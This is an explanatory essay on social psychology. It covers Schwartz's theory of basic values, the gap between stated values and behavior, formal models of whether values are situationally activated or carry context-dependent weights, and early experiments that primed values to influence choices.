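# Situational activation of values: when people's values guide what they do

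## What is a value, and what would it mean for it to have a fixed strength?

In social psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as helping others or being safe, that a person treats as a guide in life. Much of the interest in values comes from the hope that they can explain behavior, so that knowing what matters to someone would let us roughly predict what they will do. These predictions often fail, and psychologists call the difference between what people say they value and what they do the value-behavior gap. One explanation for the gap is that a value may not be activated, or mentally accessible, at the moment of choice, and so may not affect the choice. A woman may care a great deal about helping and still walk past someone who needs help because nothing on the street brought helping to mind.

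That explanation assumes that the woman still cared about helping as much as she usually does, but that this value was inactive, which may be false. Perhaps helping mattered less to her on the street than it does at home. Or perhaps her values have the same strength everywhere, and she walked on because, on balance, she preferred to. To tell these possibilities apart, we need a definition of a value, a way to measure one, and a little algebra.

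### Values, attitudes, norms and traits

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the most widely used theory of values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. Trans-situational means that the goal stays relevant when the setting changes. Honesty, for example, may bear on what someone does at work, in sport, in politics or among strangers (Schwartz, 2023, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*). A value's importance is how much it matters to a person relative to their other values.

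This breadth separates values from attitudes, which are likes and dislikes of particular things. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) point out in *Attitudes and Values* that these things can be as concrete as a mosquito in the bedroom or as abstract as capitalism. Attitudes can also be negative, whereas people mostly regard their values as good. Norms are narrower than values too. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, defines *norms* as rules about accepted behavior that support a society's underlying values. Two societies can share a value and differ in their norms. In an example from Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, both prize achievement but disagree about what to achieve, how, and when it is proper to try. A personality trait is a habit of conduct, so someone can have a value without the matching trait, as when a timid man thinks a daring life is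 the best one.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating people who deal with each other, and ensuring that the group survives. Conformity, for instance, helps with the second and third, because interactions and groups soon break down if nobody restrains their impulses.

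| Value | Central goal | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
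| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one often deals with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and welfare for all people, and care for nature | Self-transcendence |

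The rows are in the order of a circle, with the two ends of the list, universalism and self-direction, next to each other. Neighboring values on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides have conflicting ones. For example, achievement is next to power because seeking success for oneself goes well with seeking authority, and across from benevolence because seeking success tends to get in the way of helping others. The boundaries between the ten values are somewhat arbitrary, like those between colors on a color wheel, and in 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. The narrower values can separate concerns that the older scheme combines. The older scheme counts both concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety as security, but in Italy, Spain and Germany, the first strongly predicted a belief that immigration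 does harm, while the second did not predict it at all.

The evidence for the circle is mostly correlational. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1, where one falls in step as the other rises, through 0 to +1, where both rise in step. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. Researchers correlate people's ratings of every pair of values, then draw a map that places more highly correlated values closer together. Schwartz reports such maps from 210 samples in 67 countries that separate the ten values. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese translation of the newest questionnaire to 9,590 people and could distinguish all 19 values.

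The circle also implies a pattern in how values correlate with an opinion or any other variable. If the variable correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, so that a plot of all ten looks like a wave. *Basic Human Values* gives an example from a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans, who rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with universalism and hedonism.

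A 2009 experiment comes closer to showing that the oppositions exist within individual people. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used feedback designed to make participants dissatisfied with how much weight they gave to one group of values. Participants then rated compatible values as more important, including values the feedback had not mentioned, and opposing values as less important. Their ratings of values at right angles to the target did not change. So the importance people report for their values can change within a single experiment.

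### How questionnaires measure importance

Researchers have two main ways of asking people about their values. The Schwartz Value Survey, the older instrument, lists abstract terms such as social justice. Respondents first pick out the most and least important terms, then rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and asks how much the respondent is like that person, without ever mentioning values. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, which most people finish within five minutes.

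Short questionnaires are noisy. Psychologists estimate their reliability with a coefficient called alpha, which reflects how well the questions about the same value agree with each other and has a maximum of 1. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average alpha for the ten values of 0.57 in the 21-portrait version and 0.77 in the revised 57-portrait version. Noise weakens every measured correlation between values and behavior. At a reliability of 0.57, a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as about 0.30, so part of any gap between values and behavior may be measurement noise.

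The scores are relative by design. Some people rate nearly everything as important and others hardly anything, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings. Suppose Ana rates universalism 5.5 and averages 5.2 over all the questions, while Ben rates it 5.0 and averages 3.5. Ana's raw rating is higher, but her corrected score is 0.3 and Ben's is 1.5. Schwartz justifies the correction by arguing that acts usually serve some values at the expense of others, so only the trade-off matters. After the correction, nobody can score high on everything, and researchers cannot tell from these scores whether Ana cares more about everything than Ben does.

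Schwartz also keeps specific settings out of the survey questions. An older and still popular measure asks people to choose among national goals, including fighting rising prices. If that goal is replaced with creating more jobs, the number of people who count as materialists changes a good deal, depending on whether the country is suffering from inflation or unemployment. Schwartz treats this sensitivity as a defect. Leaving out settings makes sense for comparing nations, but a questionnaire that mentions no situation cannot show whether a value's importance differs between situations. Schwartz allows that people's priorities in a given setting "may vary around their trans-situational priorities" and that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about work or family.

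People may claim to hold values that they don't. Against this, Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favorably was unrelated to how important they rated values. Oyserman is more doubtful, because answers about values shift with the context of the question and people may infer their values from what they have already done.

### A tension inside the theory

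In Schwartz's account, values hold across situations. This is in tension with his claim that values influence action when they are "relevant in the context ..." and important to the person (Schwartz, 2022). People can even hold two opposing values and act on both, provided they do so in different acts, at different times and in different settings.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, including Schwartz, acknowledge in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019) that the two claims look inconsistent. To reconcile them, they distinguish a value trait, the general importance of a value to a person, from a value state, its importance during a particular activity. Someone who prizes benevolence need not always act kindly, but is especially sensitive to situations that call for kindness. Oyserman goes further, arguing that even a value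 someone sincerely endorses will not influence an act unless something makes it salient at the time. In one example, loyalty and respect for authority are associated with trust in the government when people are thinking about defense spending, but not when they are thinking about health care.

A value can be salient without being conscious. Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an act would serve one value they cherish but work against another.

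The distinction between traits and states removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a value influences choices more on some occasions than on others. There are two possible explanations, which sound nearly alike. The value's importance might stay constant but affect the choice to a varying degree. Or the importance itself might change from one occasion to the next, with the questionnaire score as a kind of average.

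### Three models of a choice

Let vᵢ(x) stand for how well option x serves value i, with negative numbers for options that damage the value. Let s stand for the situation. For each option, a person adds up how well it serves each value, then takes the option with the higher total, U. The models differ in what they multiply vᵢ(x) by.

- Fixed weights: U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)
- Activation: U(x, s) = Σ aᵢ(s) wᵢ vᵢ(x), where aᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1
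- Context weights: U(x, s) = Σ wᵢ(s) vᵢ(x)

In the fixed-weight model, each value has a global weight wᵢ, a single number for how much it counts in every choice. In the activation model, each value also has a constant importance, but the situation can reduce its effect on a choice, even to zero. In the context-weight model, a value's weight varies with the context and has no constant part. Schwartz says that a value's effect depends on its relevance and its importance, but doesn't specify how the two combine. Multiplying them is the simplest rule under which a value has no effect if either is zero.

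Suppose a man is walking to an appointment when a stranger's bag splits and her groceries spill onto the pavement. He can stop to help or walk on and arrive on time. In Schwartz's scheme, helping a stranger serves universalism rather than benevolence, which concerns people one often deals with. Arriving on time serves conformity. For this man, universalism has a weight of 0.6 and conformity 0.4. Stopping scores 1 on universalism and 0.2 on conformity, because he will still arrive, but late. Walking on scores 0 on universalism and 1 on conformity.

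With fixed weights, stopping scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and walking on scores 0.40, so he helps whenever he faces these two options.

Now suppose his phone had buzzed a minute earlier with a reminder of the appointment. In the activation model, the reminder might leave conformity fully active and lower the activation of universalism to 0.3. Stopping is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26 and walking on is still worth 0.40, so he walks on. He still cares about strangers as much as before, at 0.6. In the context-weight model, the reminder lowers how much he cares about them, say to 0.18 for universalism, and leaves conformity at 0.40. The totals are again 0.26 and 0.40, so he walks on in this model too.

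His walking on is not enough to show that fixed weights are wrong. Suppose the message also warned that latecomers lose their appointment. Stopping would then damage conformity, at say −0.6, and would score 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, less than the 0.40 for walking on. A man with constant weights would therefore walk on too. A change in behaviour counts against fixed weights only if the options stayed the same, both in fact and in the eyes of the person choosing. The second condition is hard to secure because people picture the same value through different examples. Hanel and colleagues report that when people in Brazil, India and Britain were asked to think of situations involving equality, some thought of treating children alike, others of equal pay and others of ending racism, and it was rare for more than half of a country's participants to mention the same example. A cue that brings a different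 example to mind may therefore change vᵢ(x) without changing the weights.

### Why choices alone cannot separate activation from context weights

The two versions of the buzzing phone gave identical totals because any activation model can be rewritten as a context-weight model. Multiplying aᵢ(s) by wᵢ gives a context weight, wᵢ(s), that yields the same choice every time. A context-weight model can also be rewritten as an activation model, as long as its weights are never negative and have some upper limit. We set wᵢ to the largest weight that value i has in any situation, and aᵢ(s) to its weight in situation s divided by that maximum, which keeps activation between 0 and 1 as required. Choices also don't determine the constant importance wᵢ, because a weight of 0.6 with activations of 1 and 0.3 fits exactly as well as a weight of 1.2 with activations of 0.5 and 0.15. So if nothing restricts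 activation, we cannot tell the two models apart from choices alone, however many we record.

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people to choose among, say, journeys that differ in price and duration, and want to know whether some people ignore the price. The usual method sorts respondents into two classes, one that gives the price some weight and one whose weight the analyst fixes at zero. One application implied that 90 percent of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, suspected that the method was putting people who cared a little into the zero class. They reanalyzed three sets of data and estimated the second class's weight instead of fixing it at zero. The fit improved, and for most attributes neither weight came out at zero. When they kept the zero class but let the weight vary among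 the remaining people, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2022), by contrast, compared models across ten applications in *When Zeros Count* and concluded that people do ignore some attributes, and that analysts who neglect this often get biased estimates of preferences. Both teams were separating kinds of people, whereas the activation model has to separate states of one person, but both tasks are difficult because an inactive value and an unimportant one have the same effect on a choice. The analyst's findings depend partly on how much variation the model allows among people who do care about an attribute.

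Researchers could test the activation model by measuring activation separately from people's choices, for instance by how quickly people recognize words connected with a value. They could multiply that measure by the value's importance, taken from a questionnaire, and check whether the product predicts the choice. If it didn't, that would count against the model. Asking people what was on their minds would be a poorer measure if Schwartz is right that values mostly work outside awareness. Researchers can also try to change activation through priming, which means activating an idea through an apparently unrelated task without telling the person why, but a prime that changes behavior might have changed the value's importance instead.

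Another way is to assume that a situation activates a value equally in everyone. Say Ana weighs universalism at 0.6 and conformity at 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, while Ben weighs them at 0.3 and 0.6, a ratio of 0.5. The reminder cuts universalism to 30% of its strength for both. Ana's ratio falls to 0.45 and Ben's to 0.15, so hers is still three times his. Context weights don't have this restriction, so they could put Ben's ratio above Ana's.

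Equal activation is a strong assumption, though, and it fits badly with the idea from Skimina and colleagues that people who prize a value are more sensitive to its cues. A weaker assumption, that the same cue activates a value at least as much in people who care more about it, is compatible with that idea. The factor of three may then change, but Ana, who cares more about strangers and less about punctuality than Ben, must still have the higher ratio. If the order reliably reversed while the options stayed the same, that would be evidence against this kind of activation and for context weights.

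### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's weights

Studies of whether values are stable often report whether people keep their rank relative to one another, which doesn't show whether each person's weights stay the same. Suppose three colleagues give security weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at home, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at work. The rank correlation between home and work is 1, because the colleagues stay in the same order. Yet each of them gives security half as much weight at work, and may choose differently there. The second colleague's rank could also drop while her weight stayed at 0.4, if the third came to care more about security than she does.

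A high correlation between two measurements is therefore weak evidence that the weights are fixed. If activation worked equally in everyone, people's ranks would stay the same even as the effective weights changed from one situation to the next.

### Effect sizes and selective publication

In experiments on activation, researchers usually compare a group that received a cue with one that did not. They report the effect size d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals are spread around their average. If cued people give 12 dollars to charity on average, uncued people give 10, and the standard deviation is 5 dollars, d is 0.4. With bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen cued person would give more than a randomly chosen uncued person about 61 times in 100.

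Published effect sizes tend to be too large because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. This publication bias inflates estimates most when samples are small. With 20 people in each group, d must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant by the conventional test. If the true effect is 0.1 and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be more than six times the true effect, and averaging a hundred such papers will not remove the bias.

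Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot search the results for a comparison that happened to be significant. A failed study may still go unpublished, but the filed plan lets others see that someone ran it.

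## How well do people's stated values predict what they do?

Psychologists studied the gap between people's attitudes and actions well before Schwartz proposed his circular model of values. By 1969, there was enough research on the subject for Allan Wicker to publish a review. A 1972 study by Leonard Bickman shows how wide the gap can be. He interviewed 500 people about responsibility for removing litter, and 94 percent favored removing it, but only 2 percent picked up the litter he had planted outside (described in Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992, *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*).

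These percentages show that far more people approved of picking up litter than did it, but not whether those who approved were more likely to pick it up than those who didn't, which a correlation would measure. That correlation could not have been high, because nearly everyone approved and so approval couldn't distinguish the few who acted. Even if all 10 people who picked up litter were among the 470 who approved, the correlation would be about 0.04, because another 460 approved and walked past. So the value-behavior gap may mean that people fall short of their values, or that their values poorly predict who will do what. Research on values mostly concerns prediction, and it has a small advantage over Bickman's interviews, in which people could approve of removing litter without ranking it against anything else they cared about.

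### Some values predict better than others

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared all ten of Schwartz's values with common, recurrent behaviors in three studies. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviors that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Knowing that someone values excitement therefore helps much more in predicting what they do than knowing that they value being good to their friends.

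Bardi and Schwartz think that social norms may explain why some values predict behavior better than others. Suppose an office takes up a collection for a colleague who is leaving. A man who cares little about her will probably put in ten dollars anyway, because everyone else has and they would notice if he didn't. We can't infer much about his benevolence from his donation. Nobody expects him to take up rock climbing, so if he does, he probably likes excitement. On this view, values do motivate people, but norms make those who lack a value behave like those who have it.

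A similar ranking might arise without any pressure. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) notes that people in more than 50 countries consider benevolence, universalism and self-direction the most important values, and tradition and power the least important. If almost everyone rates benevolence highly, the ratings may differ too little to predict much, as in Bickman's litter study. But universalism and self-direction are also rated highly, and they predicted behavior moderately well, so high ratings are at best part of the explanation.

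Schwartz himself later questioned the norms explanation. In a 2017 study in four countries, he and his colleagues found that behavior depends on trade-offs between the values that motivate an act and those that inhibit it. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends may still not help them move house if she cares more about what she would have to give up.

Schwartz describes an older experiment that shows such a trade-off. Ninety participants in Israel filled in a values questionnaire and divided money between themselves and an anonymous member of their group. The cooperative option gave the participant the equivalent of 1 euro and the other person 0.80. Participants could instead take 0.20 more for themselves, or choose the split that put them furthest ahead of the other person. Cooperation correlated 0.38 with benevolence and −0.37 with power, so either value alone accounted for about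 14 percent of the variation. Schwartz then split the participants at the median on both values. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 percent cooperated, compared with 35 to 43 percent in each of the other three groups.

Those figures don't quite fit a model that just adds up weighted values. Under that model, people who rated both values high, or both low, should cooperate more often than people who valued power over benevolence, but the three groups' cooperation rates were within eight percentage points of each other. With 90 participants divided into four groups, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that a strong rival value sometimes blocks another value's effect instead of only reducing it.

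### How weak is a weak correlation?

Outside the laboratory, values often explain less than 14 percent of the variation in behavior. Schwartz reports a study of 2,849 adults from the Rome area who said which coalition they had voted for in Italy's 2001 election. Universalism was the value most closely related to the vote. Its correlation with choosing the center-right was −0.28, which is about 8 percent of the variation. But age, gender, education, income, occupation and marital status were even weaker predictors, all with correlations below 0.08, and values explained almost three times as much of the variation as the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits.

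People's backgrounds may explain part of the correlation between their values and their behavior. Among 1,244 French respondents to the European Social Survey, those who valued security more tended to be less active in politics (a correlation of −0.31). Adjusting for age, gender, education, income and marital status reduced the correlation to −0.22. The same adjustment barely changed the correlation between universalism and political activity, which went from 0.28 to 0.26.

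Even an adjusted correlation doesn't show that the value produced the behavior. According to Schwartz, people tend to care more about values they can easily act on and less about those they can't. Employees with a lot of freedom at work, for instance, come to value self-direction more. A woman may prize independence because her job makes her act independently. The reverse is true of power and security, which people come to value more when they suffer hardship. A man may want money badly because he has never had any, which would weaken the correlation between wanting wealth and having it.

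The pattern also depends on the kind of behavior. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* statistically pools earlier studies in a meta-analysis of how values relate to prosocial behavior, which benefits others, and antisocial behavior, which harms them. It concludes that the motives behind the two only partly overlap, so antisocial behavior is not simply the opposite of prosocial behavior. Joyal‐Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, reports a difference of this kind in four datasets with 176,216 people from 78 countries. People more oriented toward others, for example in their values, generally scored higher on prosocial outcomes and lower on antisocial ones, and this was highly consistent across countries. People more oriented toward themselves tended to score higher on both, although the link with prosocial outcomes varied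 a lot between countries and measures. Self-orientation therefore seems to be a poor predictor of prosocial behavior, perhaps because helping others gets people ahead in some places and not in others.

### Prediction is better among people who care a lot

An ordinary correlation describes a whole sample with one number, so it can hide differences in how a value relates to behavior at low and high ratings. For example, people might rate the importance of helping from 1 to 6, with equal numbers at each rating. Those who rate it 1, 2 or 3 might volunteer one day a year on average, while those who rate it 4, 5 and 6 volunteer two, five and nine days. The best straight line through these averages rises by about 1.5 days per point. That is far too steep for the people at the bottom, whose average volunteering is the same at all three ratings, and too shallow for the people at the top.

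Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, tested whether the relation between a value and behavior varies with how important the value is to people. They used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely importance and behavior go together at several points in the distribution of importance, instead of once for everybody. One such point is the 0.9 quantile, the score that 90 percent of people fall below. In a large and varied sample, people who cared more about a value did more to express it in everyday behavior, and this relation was stronger at higher levels of importance.

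Some of the behaviors were chosen because they express values, so the result there might not be surprising. But the same pattern appeared in behavior under strong constraints, such as the share of spending that goes to clothing and footwear, which is limited by the bills people have to pay.

All of this behavior was self-reported. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the relation holds only when values and behavior are measured at about the same time. It compared the values of Australian adults, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135, with their behavior one and two years later. Highly important values still correlated significantly more strongly with behavior than less important ones did. This was true for sets of acts chosen to express particular values, and for the relation of tradition and universalism to charitable donations.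 The delay rules out a passing mood on the day of the survey as the explanation for the link with donations, but people with a lasting wish to look generous might have overstated both their values and their giving.

### Explaining the gap without activation

Activation is one possible reason values don't predict behavior better. There are several others, and most would apply even if each value always had the same weight.

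Values are more general than the specific acts they are used to predict. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, two psychologists who worked on attitudes, argued that attitudes and behavior should be measured at the same level of generality. To predict whether someone will take the bus on Monday, we should ask what she thinks of taking the bus on Monday. If we ask what she thinks of the environment, we should look at her environmental behavior as a whole. Similarly, Maio (2011) argues in *Don't Mind the Gap Between Values and Action* that values predict any particular act poorly but are likely to be the most important predictor of a person's overall behavior across many relevant acts. A person who cares deeply about the environment may still fly on holiday, and one who cares deeply about racism may not want to join a demonstration.

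I find no reason to doubt the first half of that claim, and

 the modest correlation between universalism and a single vote fits it well. There is also a simple reason to expect it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, describe an earlier study in which people chose between two options in imagined situations. People's values predicted how attractive they found the options, and so what they chose, but once the researchers took attractiveness into account, values had no further effect. In such a chain the correlations multiply. If a value has a correlation of 0.5 with the appeal of an option, and appeal has a correlation of 0.5 with choosing it, the value's correlation with the choice is only 0.25.

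Maio's argument is compatible with activation, however, because adding up many acts would also even out the lapses that occur when a value is inactive. The argument also doesn't help predict what a person will do on one particular occasion.

Self-reports probably make the gap between values and behavior look smaller than it is. People think of their values as part of who they are and want to seem consistent, so their values match the behavior they report more closely than the behavior that others report or observe, according to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*. Someone who has just told a researcher that he values helpfulness may more easily remember times he helped. But self-report bias can't explain the whole relation between values and behavior, because some studies measured behavior directly. Schwartz's participants divided real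 money, and Misgav, Shachnai and colleagues, in *Personal values and sustained attention as predictors of children's helping behavior*, tested helping in 162 children aged eight and nine. Children who ranked self-transcendence above self-enhancement helped more than the others.

Constraints widen the gap between people's values and their behavior. Parents of small children may love danger but avoid it for their children's sake, and people whose friends are strongly ethnocentric find it hard to express universalism. In both cases, people may be thinking about the value and still not act on it.

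### Disagreement about which acts express a value

People who share a value may also disagree about what it requires. Psychologists call a concrete example of a value an instantiation. Recycling, for instance, is an instantiation of protecting the environment. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that a value can motivate an act only if the person believes the act expresses it. Someone who cares about nature will want an electric car if she thinks electric cars are good for nature, and will be put off if she thinks they harm it.

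To test this, they gave 1,724 people short descriptions of choices in an online experiment with three trials. The descriptions presented a behavior neutrally, as furthering a value, or as working against it. Participants then reported their beliefs about the behavior, their attitude to it and whether they intended to do it. In all three trials, the relation between people's values and their attitudes and intentions depended strongly on their beliefs about the behavior, which determined whether the relation was positive or negative. The experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, so it doesn't show how much such beliefs matter when people have to act.

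In the notation of the three models, these beliefs change vᵢ(x), how well an option serves a value, but not the weights. They can still weaken the correlation between a value and a behavior. Suppose three quarters of a population think electric cars help nature, and among them caring about nature has a correlation of 0.5 with buying one. The remaining quarter think electric cars harm nature, and among them the correlation is −0.5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population is 0.25. Both groups act on their values to the same degree, but a researcher who assumes that electric cars are good for nature will find a gap between values and behavior.

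Something similar seems to happen between countries. Hanel and colleagues report that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less. In most European countries, people who care more about equality in the abstract also care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relation is slightly negative.

People in Brazil, India and Britain tend to think of different examples of the same value. When Hanel and colleagues asked 677 people to match such examples to values, participants could do so even when only people in another country had come up with the example. They recognized that an act served a value even if they might not have thought of it themselves. The difference therefore seems to be more about activation than belief. A Briton may agree that saving water protects the environment, yet not think of the environment when she turns on the tap.

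One act can also express several values, which complicates prediction. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Mental representations of values and behaviors*, asked people to judge how similar various behaviors and values are. Participants often associated a behavior with more than one value, and their interpretations varied most for self-enhancing behaviors. Working late might express ambition, loyalty to colleagues, or fear of losing one's job. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the weak correlations in earlier studies, because researchers usually match each behavior with a single value.

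### Do these correlations fit the activation account?

Schwartz writes that values affect behavior "only if they are activated." The correlations above are consistent with this, even though none came from studies that primed anyone, because in Schwartz's account ordinary situations activate values too. A job offer may activate achievement, and a car accident may activate security. Someone who has to divide money with a stranger is likely to think of generosity or gain without being primed.

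This defense makes the account untestable if we infer that a value was active whenever it predicted behavior and inactive whenever it didn't, because no correlation could then count against the account. Testing it requires a prediction about where the correlations will be high.

Schwartz argues that more important values come to mind more easily, so they should relate more strongly to behavior, which is the pattern Lee and colleagues found. In the activation model, a value's effective weight is its importance multiplied by its activation, so if activation rises with importance, the effective weight rises faster than importance does. Suppose, for simplicity, that importance and activation both run from 0 to 1 and are always equal. Raising importance from 0.2 to 0.4 then raises the effective weight by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16, while raising importance from 0.8 to 1 raises it by 0.36, from 0.64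 to 1.

Fixed weights can produce the same pattern, though. Economists often use a logistic rule to turn the appeal of an option into the probability that someone will choose it. For an uncommon act, three equal increases in appeal might raise the probability from 2 percent to 5, then 12, then 27. Importance matters more at the top of the scale because people at the bottom are so unlikely to perform the act that a little more concern makes little difference. For an act that most people perform, the rule implies the reverse, with probabilities rising from 73 percent to 88, 95 and 98. Researchers could therefore check whether the pattern that Lee and colleagues found also holds for very common acts. If it did, that would count against this simple version of fixed weights.

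Benevolence is harder for the activation account to explain. It is one of the most important values in most countries, so on this account it should come to mind easily and predict behavior well. Bardi and Schwartz found that it barely predicted behavior, while tradition, which most people rank near the bottom, was among the best predictors. Lee and colleagues' results don't resolve this, because they compare people who care more or less about the same value, not different values with each other. Norms might explain benevolence's weak link to behavior, if people who don't care about their friends feel obliged to help them anyway, but that explanation doesn't rely on activation.

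The questionnaire predicted donations over two years, which suggests that the weight people give a value doesn't change haphazardly from one situation to the next. That weight could still depend entirely on context, because people return to the same homes, jobs and churches, so it could average out to much the same each year.

These correlations compare different people, but the activation account is about what changes within one person from one moment to the next. To test it, researchers have to bring a value to mind in some people and not in others, then offer both groups the same choice.

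## What did the first value-priming experiments find?

The method for bringing a value to mind comes from research on memory. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes a model in which memory is a web of concepts, and activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it, making them easier to retrieve. In early experiments, people decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognized "nurse" sooner after seeing "doctor" than after "airplane."

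Social psychologists then tried to prime behavior. Maio and colleagues describe two such experiments, from 1998 and 2001. In one, people primed with helpfulness were more likely to help an experimenter after a minor accident in the laboratory, as long as helping was easy. In the other, people who had seen the words "compete", "succeed" and "achieve" did better at a word search than people who had seen neutral words. Neither experiment was designed to test a theory of values, but success and helpfulness are both on Schwartz's list of values.

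### From a cue to a choice

Suppose a woman is choosing a television just after solving a puzzle that contained words about nature. On the activation account, the words first make her concern for the environment more accessible. She then notices the line about electricity use, which she might otherwise have skipped, and gives it more weight against the price and picture quality. If the extra weight is enough to change her choice, she buys the set that uses less power. The prime can also have all the earlier effects without changing what she buys. If the efficient set costs twice as much, she may think hard about electricity and still buy the other one.

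A cue can activate a value that someone doesn't care about. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* gives the example of a song or movie that makes someone think of pleasure even though they don't consider it important. This is why activation and importance are separate in the activation model.

### Greener televisions

Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated decision-making*, tested this account in six studies. Hendriks (2020), in *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions*, describes their consumer choice task, in which participants were more likely to pick the more environmentally friendly television if an unrelated task had first primed environmental values. Verplanken and Holland also found that the prime made people pay more attention to environmental information and give it more weight, which led to the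 greener choices.

The prime worked only on people whose environmental values had high self-centrality, meaning that these values were part of how they saw themselves. The activation model predicts this if we treat self-centrality as a measure of a value's weight, because the model multiplies activation by weight.

Suppose environmental values have a weight of 0.8 for Carla and 0.1 for Dan, and a prime raises the activation of these values from 0.2 to 0.9 for both. They are choosing between two televisions. The greener one scores 1 on the environment and the other scores 0, but the other is cheaper, and the saving is worth 0.3 to each of them. Without the prime, the greener set's advantage is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to Carla and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to Dan, so both buy the cheaper one. With the prime, it is worth 0.72 to Carla, who switches to the greener set, and 0.09 to Dan, who still buys the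 cheaper one.

Choices like these don't prove that people multiply activation by weight, because adding the two could produce the same choices. Under addition, the greener set's advantage would be worth 1.0 to Carla and 0.3 to Dan without the prime, and 1.7 and 1.0 with it. If the lower price of the other set were worth 1.2, Carla would again be the only one to switch. But the prime would add 0.7 for both shoppers under addition, compared with 0.56 for Carla and only 0.07 for Dan under multiplication. Researchers can therefore learn more about which rule shoppers use from how much weight shoppers give to environmental information than from which television they buy.

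Comparing people like Carla and Dan is also a problem because an experimenter can decide at random who gets the prime, but not who cares about the environment. People who care may know more about what makes a television green, so that the prime helps them spot the greener set, while Dan, given the same prime, wouldn't know what to look for.

### Acting against a value, and thinking about oneself

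Some of the other studies activated values without a word task. In one part of the research, people who had acted against a value later made choices that agreed with it in an unrelated context. Verplanken and Holland's account implies that acting against a value can bring it to mind. A man who has just thrown a bottle in the wrong bin may be thinking about the environment when he goes to buy a television. But he may also feel guilty and want to make up for the bottle. He might then choose the greener television to relieve his guilt, even if the weight he gives the environment hasn't changed.

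Verplanken and Holland also found that drawing people's attention to themselves, without mentioning altruism, led them to donate in line with their altruistic values if those values were central to them. If a value is part of how people see themselves, thinking about themselves is apparently enough to activate it. This complicates the model, because self-centrality determines how much an active value counts and also helps determine whether the value becomes active. When a central value affects behavior more strongly, an experimenter can't easily tell which of these two effects is responsible.

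The voting study instead tested the measure of self-centrality outside the laboratory. The measure helped to predict how people voted and was distinct from their attitudes. That makes it less likely that "central" simply meant "in favor of," but it doesn't show whether anything activated the voters' values at the polls.

Later researchers applied the idea to other purchases. Hendriks describes a 2014 experiment in which people rated the attractiveness of photographs before saying how much they would pay for an electric car. Those who saw natural landscapes were willing to pay more than those who saw residential buildings, with a reported effect equivalent to a d of about 0.5. *Environmentally Sustainable Food Consumption*, a review, reports that priming environmental values also makes people give more importance to the environmental qualities of food. One study it counts as priming told participants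 to think about five environmental values, which is closer to an explicit reminder.

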